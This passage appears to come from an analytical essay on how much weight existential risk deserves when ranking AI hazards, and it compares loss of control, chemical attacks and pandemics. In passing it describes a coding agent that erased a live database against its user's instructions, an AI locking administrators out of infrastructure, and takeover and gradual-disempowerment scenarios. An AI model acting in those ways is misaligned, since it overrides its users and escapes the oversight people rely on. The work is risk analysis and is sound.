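| Extinction risk stays at 0.1% a century | 1,000 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 1% a century | 81 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% a century | 8,001 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
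| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.01% a century | 1,346 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 10% chance of two centuries at 20% and then 0.01%; otherwise 20% for ever | 805 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Birth rates stay low, with 20–30 billion people still to come | 3.5–4.75 | Lower | Lower |
| No further extinction risk on Earth for a billion years | 10 million | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| People fill the Milky Way, with 10³⁶ future lives | About 10²⁶ | Depends on how soon they spread | Depends on how soon they spread |

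## Is permanent disempowerment as bad as extinction?

If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments and economies without killing anyone, multiplying the death toll by an extra weight for existential risks would still give zero. Yet the loss might be enormous. Its size depends on what people lose by living under AI rule, and on whether a civilisation run by AI systems would have any value of its own.

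### How deadly would a takeover be?

A takeover might well kill many people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess of 25% for the chance that everyone would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. In the other 75% of cases, its rough guess is that 35% of people would die on average. On these guesses, expected deaths are about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51).

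AI systems with no preference for keeping people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth. But sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough to save them. Redwood Research thinks such a preference is about 85% likely. One reader put the probability at no more than 10–15%, partly because developers who could make an AI system care about people at all would probably have prevented the takeover.

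These guesses strongly affect a ranking by deaths. On Redwood Research's figures, a 1 in 10 million chance of takeover gives about 400 expected deaths. That is half of domain A's 800, so domain B ranks first.

### Which failures of control last?

Most of the failures of control that researchers describe in detail are not permanent. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of their economic cost. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

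- **Deviation** causes limited harm that people can easily stop. For example, a coding agent erased a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
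- **Strict loss of control** causes the greatest possible harm, and nobody can ever reverse it. The main example is extinction.

A loss of about $1.4 billion, based on a US government threshold for national-level events, separates deviation from bounded loss of control, and existential catastrophe separates bounded from strict loss of control. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. The other four are strict, and all end in extinction.

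An evaluator who applies an existential weight to all loss-of-control risks will overstate their importance. Suppose that in one year there is a 1% chance of a bounded incident that kills 1 million people and a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction. Expected deaths are 10,000 from the incident and 800 from extinction. Multiplying both by 100 gives a score of 1,080,000, while multiplying only the extinction deaths by 100 gives 90,000. A bounded loss of control should count the same as a chemical attack with the same death toll, unless it makes a permanent loss of control more likely.

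Stix and colleagues exclude permanent disempowerment from the 12 scenarios because its nature is uncertain, and their method could hardly have included it anyway. They use a single estimate of economic cost to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop, so the two scores always rise together. A rich and peaceful world under permanent AI rule might have almost no economic cost, even though it would never end. However, Stix and colleagues describe their upper boundary as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which would place such a world with extinction.

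### From many small harms to collapse

Stix and colleagues warn that people could lose control so gradually that nobody could say when it happened. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of danger accumulative and contrasts it with the decisive kind that people usually picture. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources to make paper clips. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, which weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

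Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035:

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda become so convincing that people can hardly tell what is true.
2. Criminals take over household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids.
3. Governments adopt mass surveillance. People censor themselves, and many stop trusting public institutions and the media.
4. Automated trading and deceptive financial products make markets fragile.
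5. A cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and distrust hampers attempts to restore order.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

The last step is the hardest to believe. Civilisations have collapsed before, and people elsewhere carried on or later rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That helps explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent.

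Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason why accumulative risk would be less likely than decisive risk, but gives no probabilities and calls for computer simulations to test the idea. Until we have probabilities, an evaluator should apply an existential weight only to the share of collapses that people could never reverse. Ord's estimates put that share at about 1 in 50 for full-scale nuclear war.

### From automation to permanent disempowerment

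People could also lose control without any collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems can fill all these roles, that need disappears:

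1. Companies replace workers and managers with AI systems, because competitors that insist on close human oversight fall behind.
2. People earn less and have less to spend, so companies produce less of what people want and more of what AI-run businesses want.
3. Governments collect most of their taxes from AI profits and need fewer human officials and soldiers. They have less reason to keep citizens content, as happens in some states that live on oil revenue.
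4. AI-run security forces predict and suppress protests, so people can no longer threaten to revolt.
5. AI systems produce most news and entertainment and become many people's closest companions, which gives them influence over what people want.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, if voters demand generous payments to replace their lost wages, they become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

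Humanity could be permanently disempowered without any AI system deceiving anyone or disobeying an order. Testing whether one model can copy itself or evade its operators would therefore miss this danger. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking society instead, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions.

Permanent disempowerment could be comfortable or terrible. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may even grow richer, but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they can't compete with AI systems for land, energy and raw materials, and struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the poorer outcome, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive.

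Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people who saw themselves losing control would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion, and cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. That example also supports Jedlička, since many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway. AI companies might be harder to stop if governments depended on them for revenue and security, but nobody knows whether resistance would succeed.

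Jedlička's objection is a reason to think permanent disempowerment is less likely, but it doesn't make the outcome less bad. Jedlička also expects conflict over AI to be very disruptive, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

### What would survivors lose?

People who permanently lose control to AI systems might still live comfortably and lose no welfare. If 8 billion people governed by AI systems were as happy as 8 billion people who governed themselves, and both populations lasted equally long, the total view would rank the two futures equally and give no weight to the loss of control. Many of the weights calculated so far assume a constant population on Earth. On that assumption, someone who accepts the total view could give extinction a weight of 8,000 and comfortable disempowerment a weight of zero.

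Most people would probably feel that something had gone badly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a world to cattle on an industrial farm, which live among systems they neither understand nor influence. If self-government matters for its own sake, everyone loses something even if they are happy. A person-affecting view can count this loss too, because people who are already alive suffer it. If permanently losing self-government is a tenth as bad as dying, disempowering 8 billion people is as bad as 800 million deaths. A 1 in 1 million chance of it would tie with domain B.

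The tenth is only an illustration. Billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out, and few would say this is nearly as bad as death. But they can still hope that they or their children will live to see a revolution or reform.

Survivors would also lose the chance of a better future. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if living standards never fell, humanity would lose an enormous amount because it could no longer direct resources towards its own goals. Suppose AI systems confine people to Earth for a billion years, allowing 10¹⁶ future lives, when people would otherwise have filled the Milky Way and had 10³⁶. On the total view, if only human lives count, humanity would keep one part in 10²⁰ of its future, so disempowerment would be practically as bad as extinction.

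MacAskill questions this kind of arithmetic in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate. He imagines a large, happy and peaceful society that stays in the solar system for 5 billion years. About 10²² stars may be within reach, so on the total view this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. On that view, it would be better to give up this society for a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal civilisation around every star, with near-certain extinction otherwise. MacAskill finds that conclusion wild, though he thinks every alternative has serious problems too. If extra lives add less and less value as their number grows, people who live well under AI rule might keep a good part of what matters.

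### Would a future run by AI be worth anything?

So far we have counted only human lives. But AI systems that took over would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, even if they killed everyone. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a takeover therefore affects how good future civilisation is more than whether it exists. If AI minds can live well, the total view counts their well-being just as it counts ours.

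Let c be the chance that AI successors are conscious. Let v be the value of their civilisation, if they are, as a share of the value of a human-run one. On average they replace c × v of the lost future, and the existential weight falls from w to

1 + (1 − c × v) × (w − 1)

The table shows what happens to a weight of 1,001 when AI systems kill everyone and replace them.

| AI successors | Chance they are conscious (c) | Value of their civilisation if so (v) | Weight |
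|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly not conscious | 0% | – | 1,001 |
| Perhaps conscious, with mostly alien values | 50% | 20% | 901 |
| Conscious, with half as good a future | 100% | 50% | 501 |
| Conscious, with an equally good future | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Perhaps conscious, with more suffering than happiness | 50% | −50% | 1,251 |

The best argument for a large reduction is that we know very little about how good any distant civilisation would be. Someone who prefers a future with civilisation to an empty one, but thinks nobody can predict which civilisations would be better, has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. Human control doesn't guarantee a good future, and people who expect humanity to go on mistreating animals, or to mistreat conscious machines, might even think AI systems would do better, which would put v above 100%.

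Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, argued in Tremlett's debate that AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. David Manheim thought the most likely outcome by default was a takeover by non-sentient AI, because nobody knows how to create sentience. On the total view, a galaxy of machines that felt nothing would have no value, however intelligent the machines were.

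But anyone who relies on the largest estimates of future lives already assumes that machines can be conscious, because most of those lives would be digital minds. If machines can't be conscious, the human future is also much smaller than those estimates suggest. If they can, people who stayed in control could try to find out which machines are conscious and build those, while AI systems indifferent to the question might build whichever machines worked most efficiently.

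Even conscious AI systems might want things that are worth little. Kasirzadeh describes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could care only about paper clips. A ruling AI system might also create workers that suffer. On Frick's view that humanity is itself worth conserving, a thriving civilisation of machines would not replace what people had lost.

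Nobody can confidently estimate c, the probability that AI successors would be conscious, or v, how well they would do compared with people. But c × v has to be about 0.9 for AI successors to cut a large weight by a factor of ten, so we would have to be nearly certain that they would be conscious and would do almost as well as people. Setting both c and v to 0.5 reduces the weight by only a quarter, which is very little compared with the uncertainty about how long humanity would last.

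Another civilisation might also replace ours if people went extinct from other causes. MacAskill thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. The chance that nobody replaces us is then about 25%. If the replacements would do as well as people, a weight of 1,001 falls to 251. Mogensen finds it plausible that evolution would not produce another technological culture like ours. If only aliens could replace us, the weight would be 501.

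### Survival or a better future?

If an AI takeover is bad mainly because of the future that follows, other events that shape the future may matter just as much. This idea led to a debate in March 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to find the most effective ways of doing good. Participants in the forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) discussed whether it is better "on the margin" to reduce the chance of our extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive.

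The organisers' *Discussion Thread* defined "our" as covering all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. By that definition, an AI civilisation that had killed every human would count as survival. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays with MacAskill, therefore put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%. Colbourn, who doubted that AI successors would count, put the chance at about 90% unless governments enforced a moratorium. Much of the gap between their estimates comes from whether AI successors count as survivors, though they probably also disagree about how likely a takeover is.

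MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, compare the two goals with a simple model:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best future that people could realistically achieve. In MacAskill's example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the overall expected value is their product, 8%. Raising S to 100% would increase this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising F to 100% would increase it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F to 12.5% would do as much good as raising S to 100%.

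The factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, and nobody expects to do either. On the same figures, adding one percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one point to S. The result also depends on F being low. If F were 80%, like S, the two problems would be equally large. MacAskill puts F below 10% because he thinks the best futures could be vastly better than what most people would call a utopia. Someone who thinks a peaceful, happy society already has most of the possible value would put F much higher.

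Permanent disempowerment fits awkwardly into this model. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) treats disempowerment by "valueless AIs" as a failure to survive, but if the AI systems' civilisation would have some value, a takeover lowers F instead. Maxime Riche, who took part in the 2025 debate, pointed out that work on AI alignment and governance is therefore one of the best ways to improve futures in which "we" survive. Evaluators who test for loss of control may be serving both survival and flourishing.

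Critics mainly doubt that anyone can improve the distant future on purpose. Riche quotes an objection that the future's complexity and the lack of evidence make this much harder than reducing existential risk. MacAskill accepts that this is the weakest point in his argument, but notes that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, and that he was very sceptical of it.

Mogensen objects that extinction lasts for ever, whereas the effects of a change in values or institutions tend to fade. MacAskill replies that advanced AI could make such changes permanent. A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. It could use the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill thinks such a lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's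 gut reaction is that extinction is at least as likely, though he hasn't thought about it much.

This disagreement is partly about labels. If a permanent dictatorship destroys most of humanity's expected future, it is already an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition. The harder question is whether to push for a particular kind of future. Tyler John, another participant, roughly holds that such efforts are just long-term power grabs by people with certain values, though John calls this view cynical and oversimplified. The criticism applies less to MacAskill's own aim, which is for society to keep its options open and decide through careful reflection. Some readers thought people should ensure survival first and improve the future later. A reply on the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essays, called that argument overstated. The argument would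 fail if a lock-in happened before people could improve the future.

In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wrote that the essays had dramatically changed his mind about what to work on, though by then he worked for Forethought. Tremlett (2026) invited further criticism that April in *Better Futures Highlight Week*.

### Ranking existential outcomes separately

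Giving every existential catastrophe the same weight means assuming that futures are either extremely good or almost worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three possible reasons to believe this and finds none of them convincing. Any society that survives might converge on a near-best form, value might have an upper limit that most good futures come close to, or the best uses of resources might be far better than all others. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* adds that we should be uncertain about all three, and that averaging over this uncertainty gives many futures a value between the two extremes.

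Suppose humanity's prospects score 100. A 1% chance of extinction lowers the expected score by 1 point, while a 10% chance of a permanent drop to 60 lowers it by 4. If an existential catastrophe requires a loss of at least 50%, the drop to 60 doesn't qualify, so a ranking that gives extra weight only to existential catastrophes would give no extra weight to the larger expected loss.

An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each outcome as

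probability × 8 billion × (d + h + k × (w − 1))

In the table, d is the share of people who die, h is the average harm to survivors as a fraction of the harm of dying, and k is the share of the future's value that is lost. Scores are in units of 8 billion deaths and leave out probability. They assume that permanently losing self-government is a tenth as bad as dying, and the values of k are illustrative.

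| Outcome | Share of the future lost (k) | Score if later lives don't count (w = 1) | Score if w = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nobody replaces humanity | 100% | 1 | 101 |
| A pandemic kills everyone, and another species or aliens probably replace humanity | 25% | 1 | 26 |
| AI systems kill everyone and build a poor replacement | 90% | 1 | 91 |
| AI systems take over and kill half of humanity | 90% | 0.55 | 90.55 |
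| AI systems take over gradually and people live comfortably | 50% | 0.1 | 50.1 |
| Bounded loss of control kills 1 million people | 0% | 0.000125 | 0.000125 |

For someone who counts only people alive now, comfortable disempowerment is a tenth as bad as extinction. With a weight of 101, comfortable disempowerment could be half as bad as the worst extinction and still worse than a pandemic that killed everyone. The number of people the AI systems kill then hardly affects the score. Someone who thinks the AI systems' civilisation would be as good as ours would set k near zero, and the number of deaths would matter again.

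The scores for permanent outcomes in the last column differ by less than a factor of four, but even comfortable disempowerment scores about 400,000 times as high as a bounded failure that kills 1 million people. An evaluator who doesn't know whether machines can be conscious can therefore still make progress by estimating how likely people are to regain control after each kind of failure.

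## Are chemical and radiological harms really bounded?

The existential weight has not affected Domain B's score, on the assumption that people would recover from its worst attack. That assumption could fail if a chemical or radiological attack killed far more people than past ones have, or if a small attack started a chain of events that ended in existential catastrophe.

### What past releases did

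In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000 (Jiji Press, 2026, *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*). The cult wanted to hasten Armageddon, so restraint does not explain the low death toll. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that the cult killed 27 people in more than a dozen attacks.

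Governments have killed many more. In March 1988, Saddam Hussein's forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja in northern Iraq with poison gas. *Halabja massacre* (Alexander, 2018) reports that about 5,000 people died, most of them women and children. Middle East Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* records 40 chemical attacks on Kurdish targets between April 1987 and August 1988.

The deadliest release of the period was an accident. In December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that reached more than half a million people, according to the German broadcaster DW. Chemistry World gives three death tolls: 5,295 in official records, 15,248 on the state welfare commissioner's list up to 1997, and 22,872 in an estimate by survivors' organisations up to 2010. The tolls differ because they cover different periods, and some victims died years after the leak.

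Radiological accidents have killed far fewer people. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and friends and relatives passed around the radioactive material inside for days before anyone recognised it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources* reports that four people died. Officials screened about 112,000 others and found 249 contaminated. The worst contamination covered about one square kilometre. Workers demolished seven houses and removed more than 275 lorry loads of waste, and the clean-up ended within six months.

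Even the highest figure for Bhopal's death toll is about 1 in 350,000 of the people alive now. It would take about 35,000 disasters of that size to kill a tenth of humanity, which is Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe. Domain B's 10,000 deaths are already twice the toll at Halabja, which was attacked by a state.

### Why the harm runs out

A poison or a radioactive powder cannot multiply. Victims can carry traces of it to other people, as happened in Goiânia, but spreading the material dilutes it. To kill ten times as many people, attackers would need a release roughly ten times as large, or ten separate ones.

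A contagious disease spreads on its own. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than 8 billion new cases in the 33rd round of infection. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the size of the first release does not limit the final toll.

This physical difference is better evidence for the bound than the historical record, which is too short to rule out extinction. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord points out that people have survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries. If those dangers had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 500 million, so the natural risk must be much lower. But armies have used modern chemical weapons for little more than a century, and AI systems that might help someone make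 them are only a few years old.

Ord adds that we can learn little about future attacks from past ones if many times more people gain the tools to carry them out. AI could therefore make chemical attacks much more frequent. It could also make them deadlier, but the amount of poison would still limit the harm each one could do.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) similarly distinguishes local harm from harm that can spread through a whole system. It argues that people should treat uncertainty differently when global harm is possible, and warns that global connections now carry effects to places that used to be insulated. The effects of a chemical attack might spread through trade and politics far beyond the area the gas reaches.

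### Pandemics and nuclear war

Pandemics have killed far more people than any chemical release. Ord estimates that the Black Death killed between 5% and 14% of the world's population, and that the 1918 influenza killed about 5%. The same shares of today's population would be between 400 million and 1.1 billion people.

Ord nevertheless puts the chance of existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at only about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 30 for an engineered one. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and it favours deadliness only as far as that helps them spread. Someone designing a weapon might be trying to kill as many people as possible.

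Nuclear weapons do not multiply on their own, but countries have built thousands of them, and smoke from burning cities could cool the climate far from any target. Still, Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that no known scientific pathway leads from all-out nuclear war with present arsenals to human extinction. He also knows of no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation, though larger arsenals could change this. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its direct effects would be much closer to those in Goiânia.

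A nuclear war or a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, so whether the harm from either is bounded depends on what the survivors could do afterwards.

### Would the survivors recover?

Few people have studied whether humanity would survive a collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for the subject and that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which they no longer exist. The most detailed study is by Rodriguez, formerly of Rethink Priorities, who asked how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation of a collapse.

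| Share of people who die | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| Between 99.999% and 99.9999% | Between 80,000 and 8,000 | None assumed | Becomes more likely than not |

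Rodriguez expects food and supplies left in shops and warehouses to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought that killed one group would leave others alive.

Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is also a 10% chance of something that kills every group, such as a disease or a very long winter, extinction is at least 10% likely however many groups there are.

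Rodriguez calls the work a first step. The section on surviving without modern food, water and power took five to ten hours and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. Another reason for doubt is that more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. The estimates also leave out lasting tyranny, centuries of stagnation and a second disaster, any of which could turn survival into an existential catastrophe.

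Even if people rebuilt, they might have worse prospects than we have. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that each civilisation uses up the easiest fuels and ores, so the next one develops more slowly and spends longer in danger. If r is the annual chance of collapse and N is the number of years before people can settle other stars, then

chance of getting there without a collapse = (1 − r)ᴺ

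With r at 0.1% and 40 years of the dangerous period to go, our chance of getting through it is 96%. A rebuilt civilisation would have to go through the whole period again, which takes 120 years in this example. Its chance is 84% if scarcer resources make the period 1.4 times as long, and 15% if they make it 16 times as long. A collapse followed by certain recovery would then lose between an eighth and five-sixths of what extinction would lose.

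Arepo admits that the multiplier is extremely hard to estimate, even to within orders of magnitude. Metal left in ruined cities might make rebuilding easier, at least for the first few centuries. But if the higher figure is right, a nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe even if people recovered from it.

None of these doubts applies directly to domain B, whose attack would leave nearly everyone alive.

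### How a limited attack could do lasting damage

An attack could still matter for the long run by making some larger disaster more likely. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord measures a factor by how far total existential risk would fall without it. He thinks removing any chance of war between great powers would cut the century's total existential risk of 1 in 6 by about a tenth, or about 1 in 60. By comparison, he puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1 million.

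A chemical attack might start a great-power war if one nuclear power blamed another for it, much as the murder of two people in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a war that killed millions. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a forum post by poppinfresh (2022), estimates a 35% chance of serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster caused by such a war. These figures suggest that a great-power war, if it happened, would have about a 4% chance of ending in existential disaster. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a wider range of 0.05% to 2% for existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century.

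A frightened government might also take emergency powers and never give them up. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a feared catastrophe do more harm than good. AI-run security forces could make such measures permanent. Japan responded much more mildly to the Tokyo attack. It banned the production and possession of sarin, passed a law to support victims of crime, and remained a democracy.

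Distrust after an attack could also weaken cooperation on AI. poppinfresh argues that international tension makes it harder for countries to manage shared dangers and encourages them to build military technology faster. Two governments that blamed each other for an attack might refuse to agree to limits on AI, or cut safety tests short to get ahead. But tension may lead countries to develop better defences, and if they adopt different policies, they are less likely to all make the same mistake. poppinfresh was too unsure of the overall effect to include it in the numerical model.

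Some disasters have brought countries together. In *Statement by Director-General, Fernando Arias*, Arias (2021) credits the horror at Halabja with spurring the effort that led to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union both sent experts or equipment to Goiânia. During COVID-19, however, Ord saw only a few months of unity before people divided along national and political lines.

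Ord is sceptical of arguments that rely on two disasters coinciding. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. A chemical or radiological attack therefore matters as a risk factor mainly if it makes the larger disaster more likely, or if it is one of many small shocks that build up, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

### What chance would put B level with A?

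Let q be the chance that one of B's attacks leads to an existential catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. B has an 8% chance of an attack each year, so it contributes an existential risk of 0.08 × q. A's direct risk is 1 in 10 million. The two are equal when

0.08 × q = 1/10,000,000, which gives q = 1/800,000.

If more than 1 attack in 800,000 would end in existential catastrophe, B's indirect risk is greater than A's direct risk. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that w is again the existential weight. Then

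- A's score = 800 × w
- B's score = 800 + w × 0.08 × q × 8,000,000,000

With a weight of 1,000, A scores 800,000. The table shows B's score at the same weight, for the original attack and for one that kills ten times as many people.

| Chance that an attack leads to existential catastrophe (q) | B's score if the attack kills 10,000 | B's score if the attack kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 8,000 |
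| 1 in 8 million | 80,800 | 88,000 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 800,800 | 808,000 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 8,000,800 | 8,008,000 |

When q is 1 in 800,000, making the attack ten times as deadly raises B's score by less than 1%, while making q ten times as large raises it almost tenfold. With a weight this large, B's rank depends almost entirely on q, so the attack's death toll hardly matters unless a deadlier attack is also more likely to start a war. Without the extra weight, B would score 1,600 at the same q, and half of that would come from the attack itself, so the death toll would still matter.

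A 1 in 800,000 chance that an attack ends in existential catastrophe is easy to believe. If a great-power war has a 4% chance of ending that way, the attack would need only a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting such a war. But most forecasts of extinction from AI are far above A's 1 in 10 million. To match the superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 a year, about 1 attack in 1,600 would have to end in existential catastrophe, so 1 in 64 would have to start a great-power war. To match the bottom of 80,000 Hours' range, more than 2 in 5 would have to start one.

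Even 1 in 64 seems too high for a typical terrorist attack, because most victims' governments would have no reason to blame a rival power. We can't determine the risk from the historical record. None of the 40 chemical attacks on Kurdish targets started a great-power war, but if each had carried an independent 1 in 20 chance of starting one, there would still have been a 13% chance that none did.

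It is also unclear whether q is positive. If an attack frightened countries into cooperating, it might prevent more existential catastrophes than it caused. Suppose each attack reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 800,000. With a weight of 1,000, B's score would be 800 − 800,000, or −799,200, which implies that evaluators should welcome chemical attacks. Nobody should accept that conclusion, which comes from multiplying a guess by 1,000 when the guess might have the wrong sign.

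Almost any misfortune, even a bank failure or a bounded AI accident, could contribute to a war. Ord worries that people will use the idea of a risk factor to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. An evaluator could guard against this by counting indirect risk only where there is evidence of a particular route, such as intelligence reports that a group hopes to provoke a war between nuclear powers. The same rule would have to apply to every domain, including loss of control.

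### Which domains are bounded?

The direct effects of chemical and radiological attacks are bounded, and their indirect effects are probably too small to rank these attacks above loss of control on most forecasts. Biological attacks that use a toxin, or a germ that doesn't pass between people, are limited in the same way, but an engineered disease that spreads easily has no such limit. OpenAI already gives biological tests priority over chemical ones.

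Cyberattacks also span both, though for a different reason. Most hit one organisation or network. Sienicki and Sienicki note that backup systems, alternative suppliers and emergency services can keep a disruption local. It becomes systemic when it spreads between sectors that depend on one another, such as electricity, communications and finance, faster than these safeguards can contain it. Rodriguez's estimates suggest that people would probably survive even a worldwide failure of power, food and water systems. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe by starting a war or by helping an AI system escape its operators' control.

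| Domain | Bounded? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Yes | The poison cannot multiply |
| Radiological | Yes | The material cannot multiply, and people can clean it up |
| Biological | Partly | Some agents spread between people and others do not |
| Cyberattack | Partly | Most failures stay local, but some could spread or help an AI system escape |
| Loss of control | Partly | People can correct some failures and not others |
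| Nuclear war | Uncertain | Survivors would probably recover, perhaps with worse prospects |

As with loss of control, a single existential weight for all of biology would overrate a test about a toxin or underrate one about a contagious disease. A single weight for all cyberattacks would have the same problem, because breaking into one company's payroll does bounded harm, while the harm from copying an AI system's weights out of a secure laboratory may not be bounded.

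## Does concern about extinction draw effort away from nearer harms?

An evaluator who moves loss of control up the list has less time for whatever moves down. Critics say that fear of a hypothetical disaster has already drawn effort across AI research and policy away from people whom AI is harming now. If they are right, giving extinction extra weight has a drawback that none of the scores so far reflects.

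### The objection from 2023 to 2026

Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* feared that stories about superintelligence distract from pressing current issues. This became a public dispute in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial soon urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

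In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how concern about extinction might draw effort away from nearer harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study every risk, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on extinction should continue, but object to making it a global priority.

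They also claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known harms, but that putting known harms first would not impair work on extinction. They argue that a machine could do without people only after someone had automated mining, power stations and chip factories, and that each step would give people a chance to intervene. This makes waiting look safer, but competition may push companies through these steps anyway, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Work on known harms can also impair work on extinction, because it takes time that could go to preventing loss of control.

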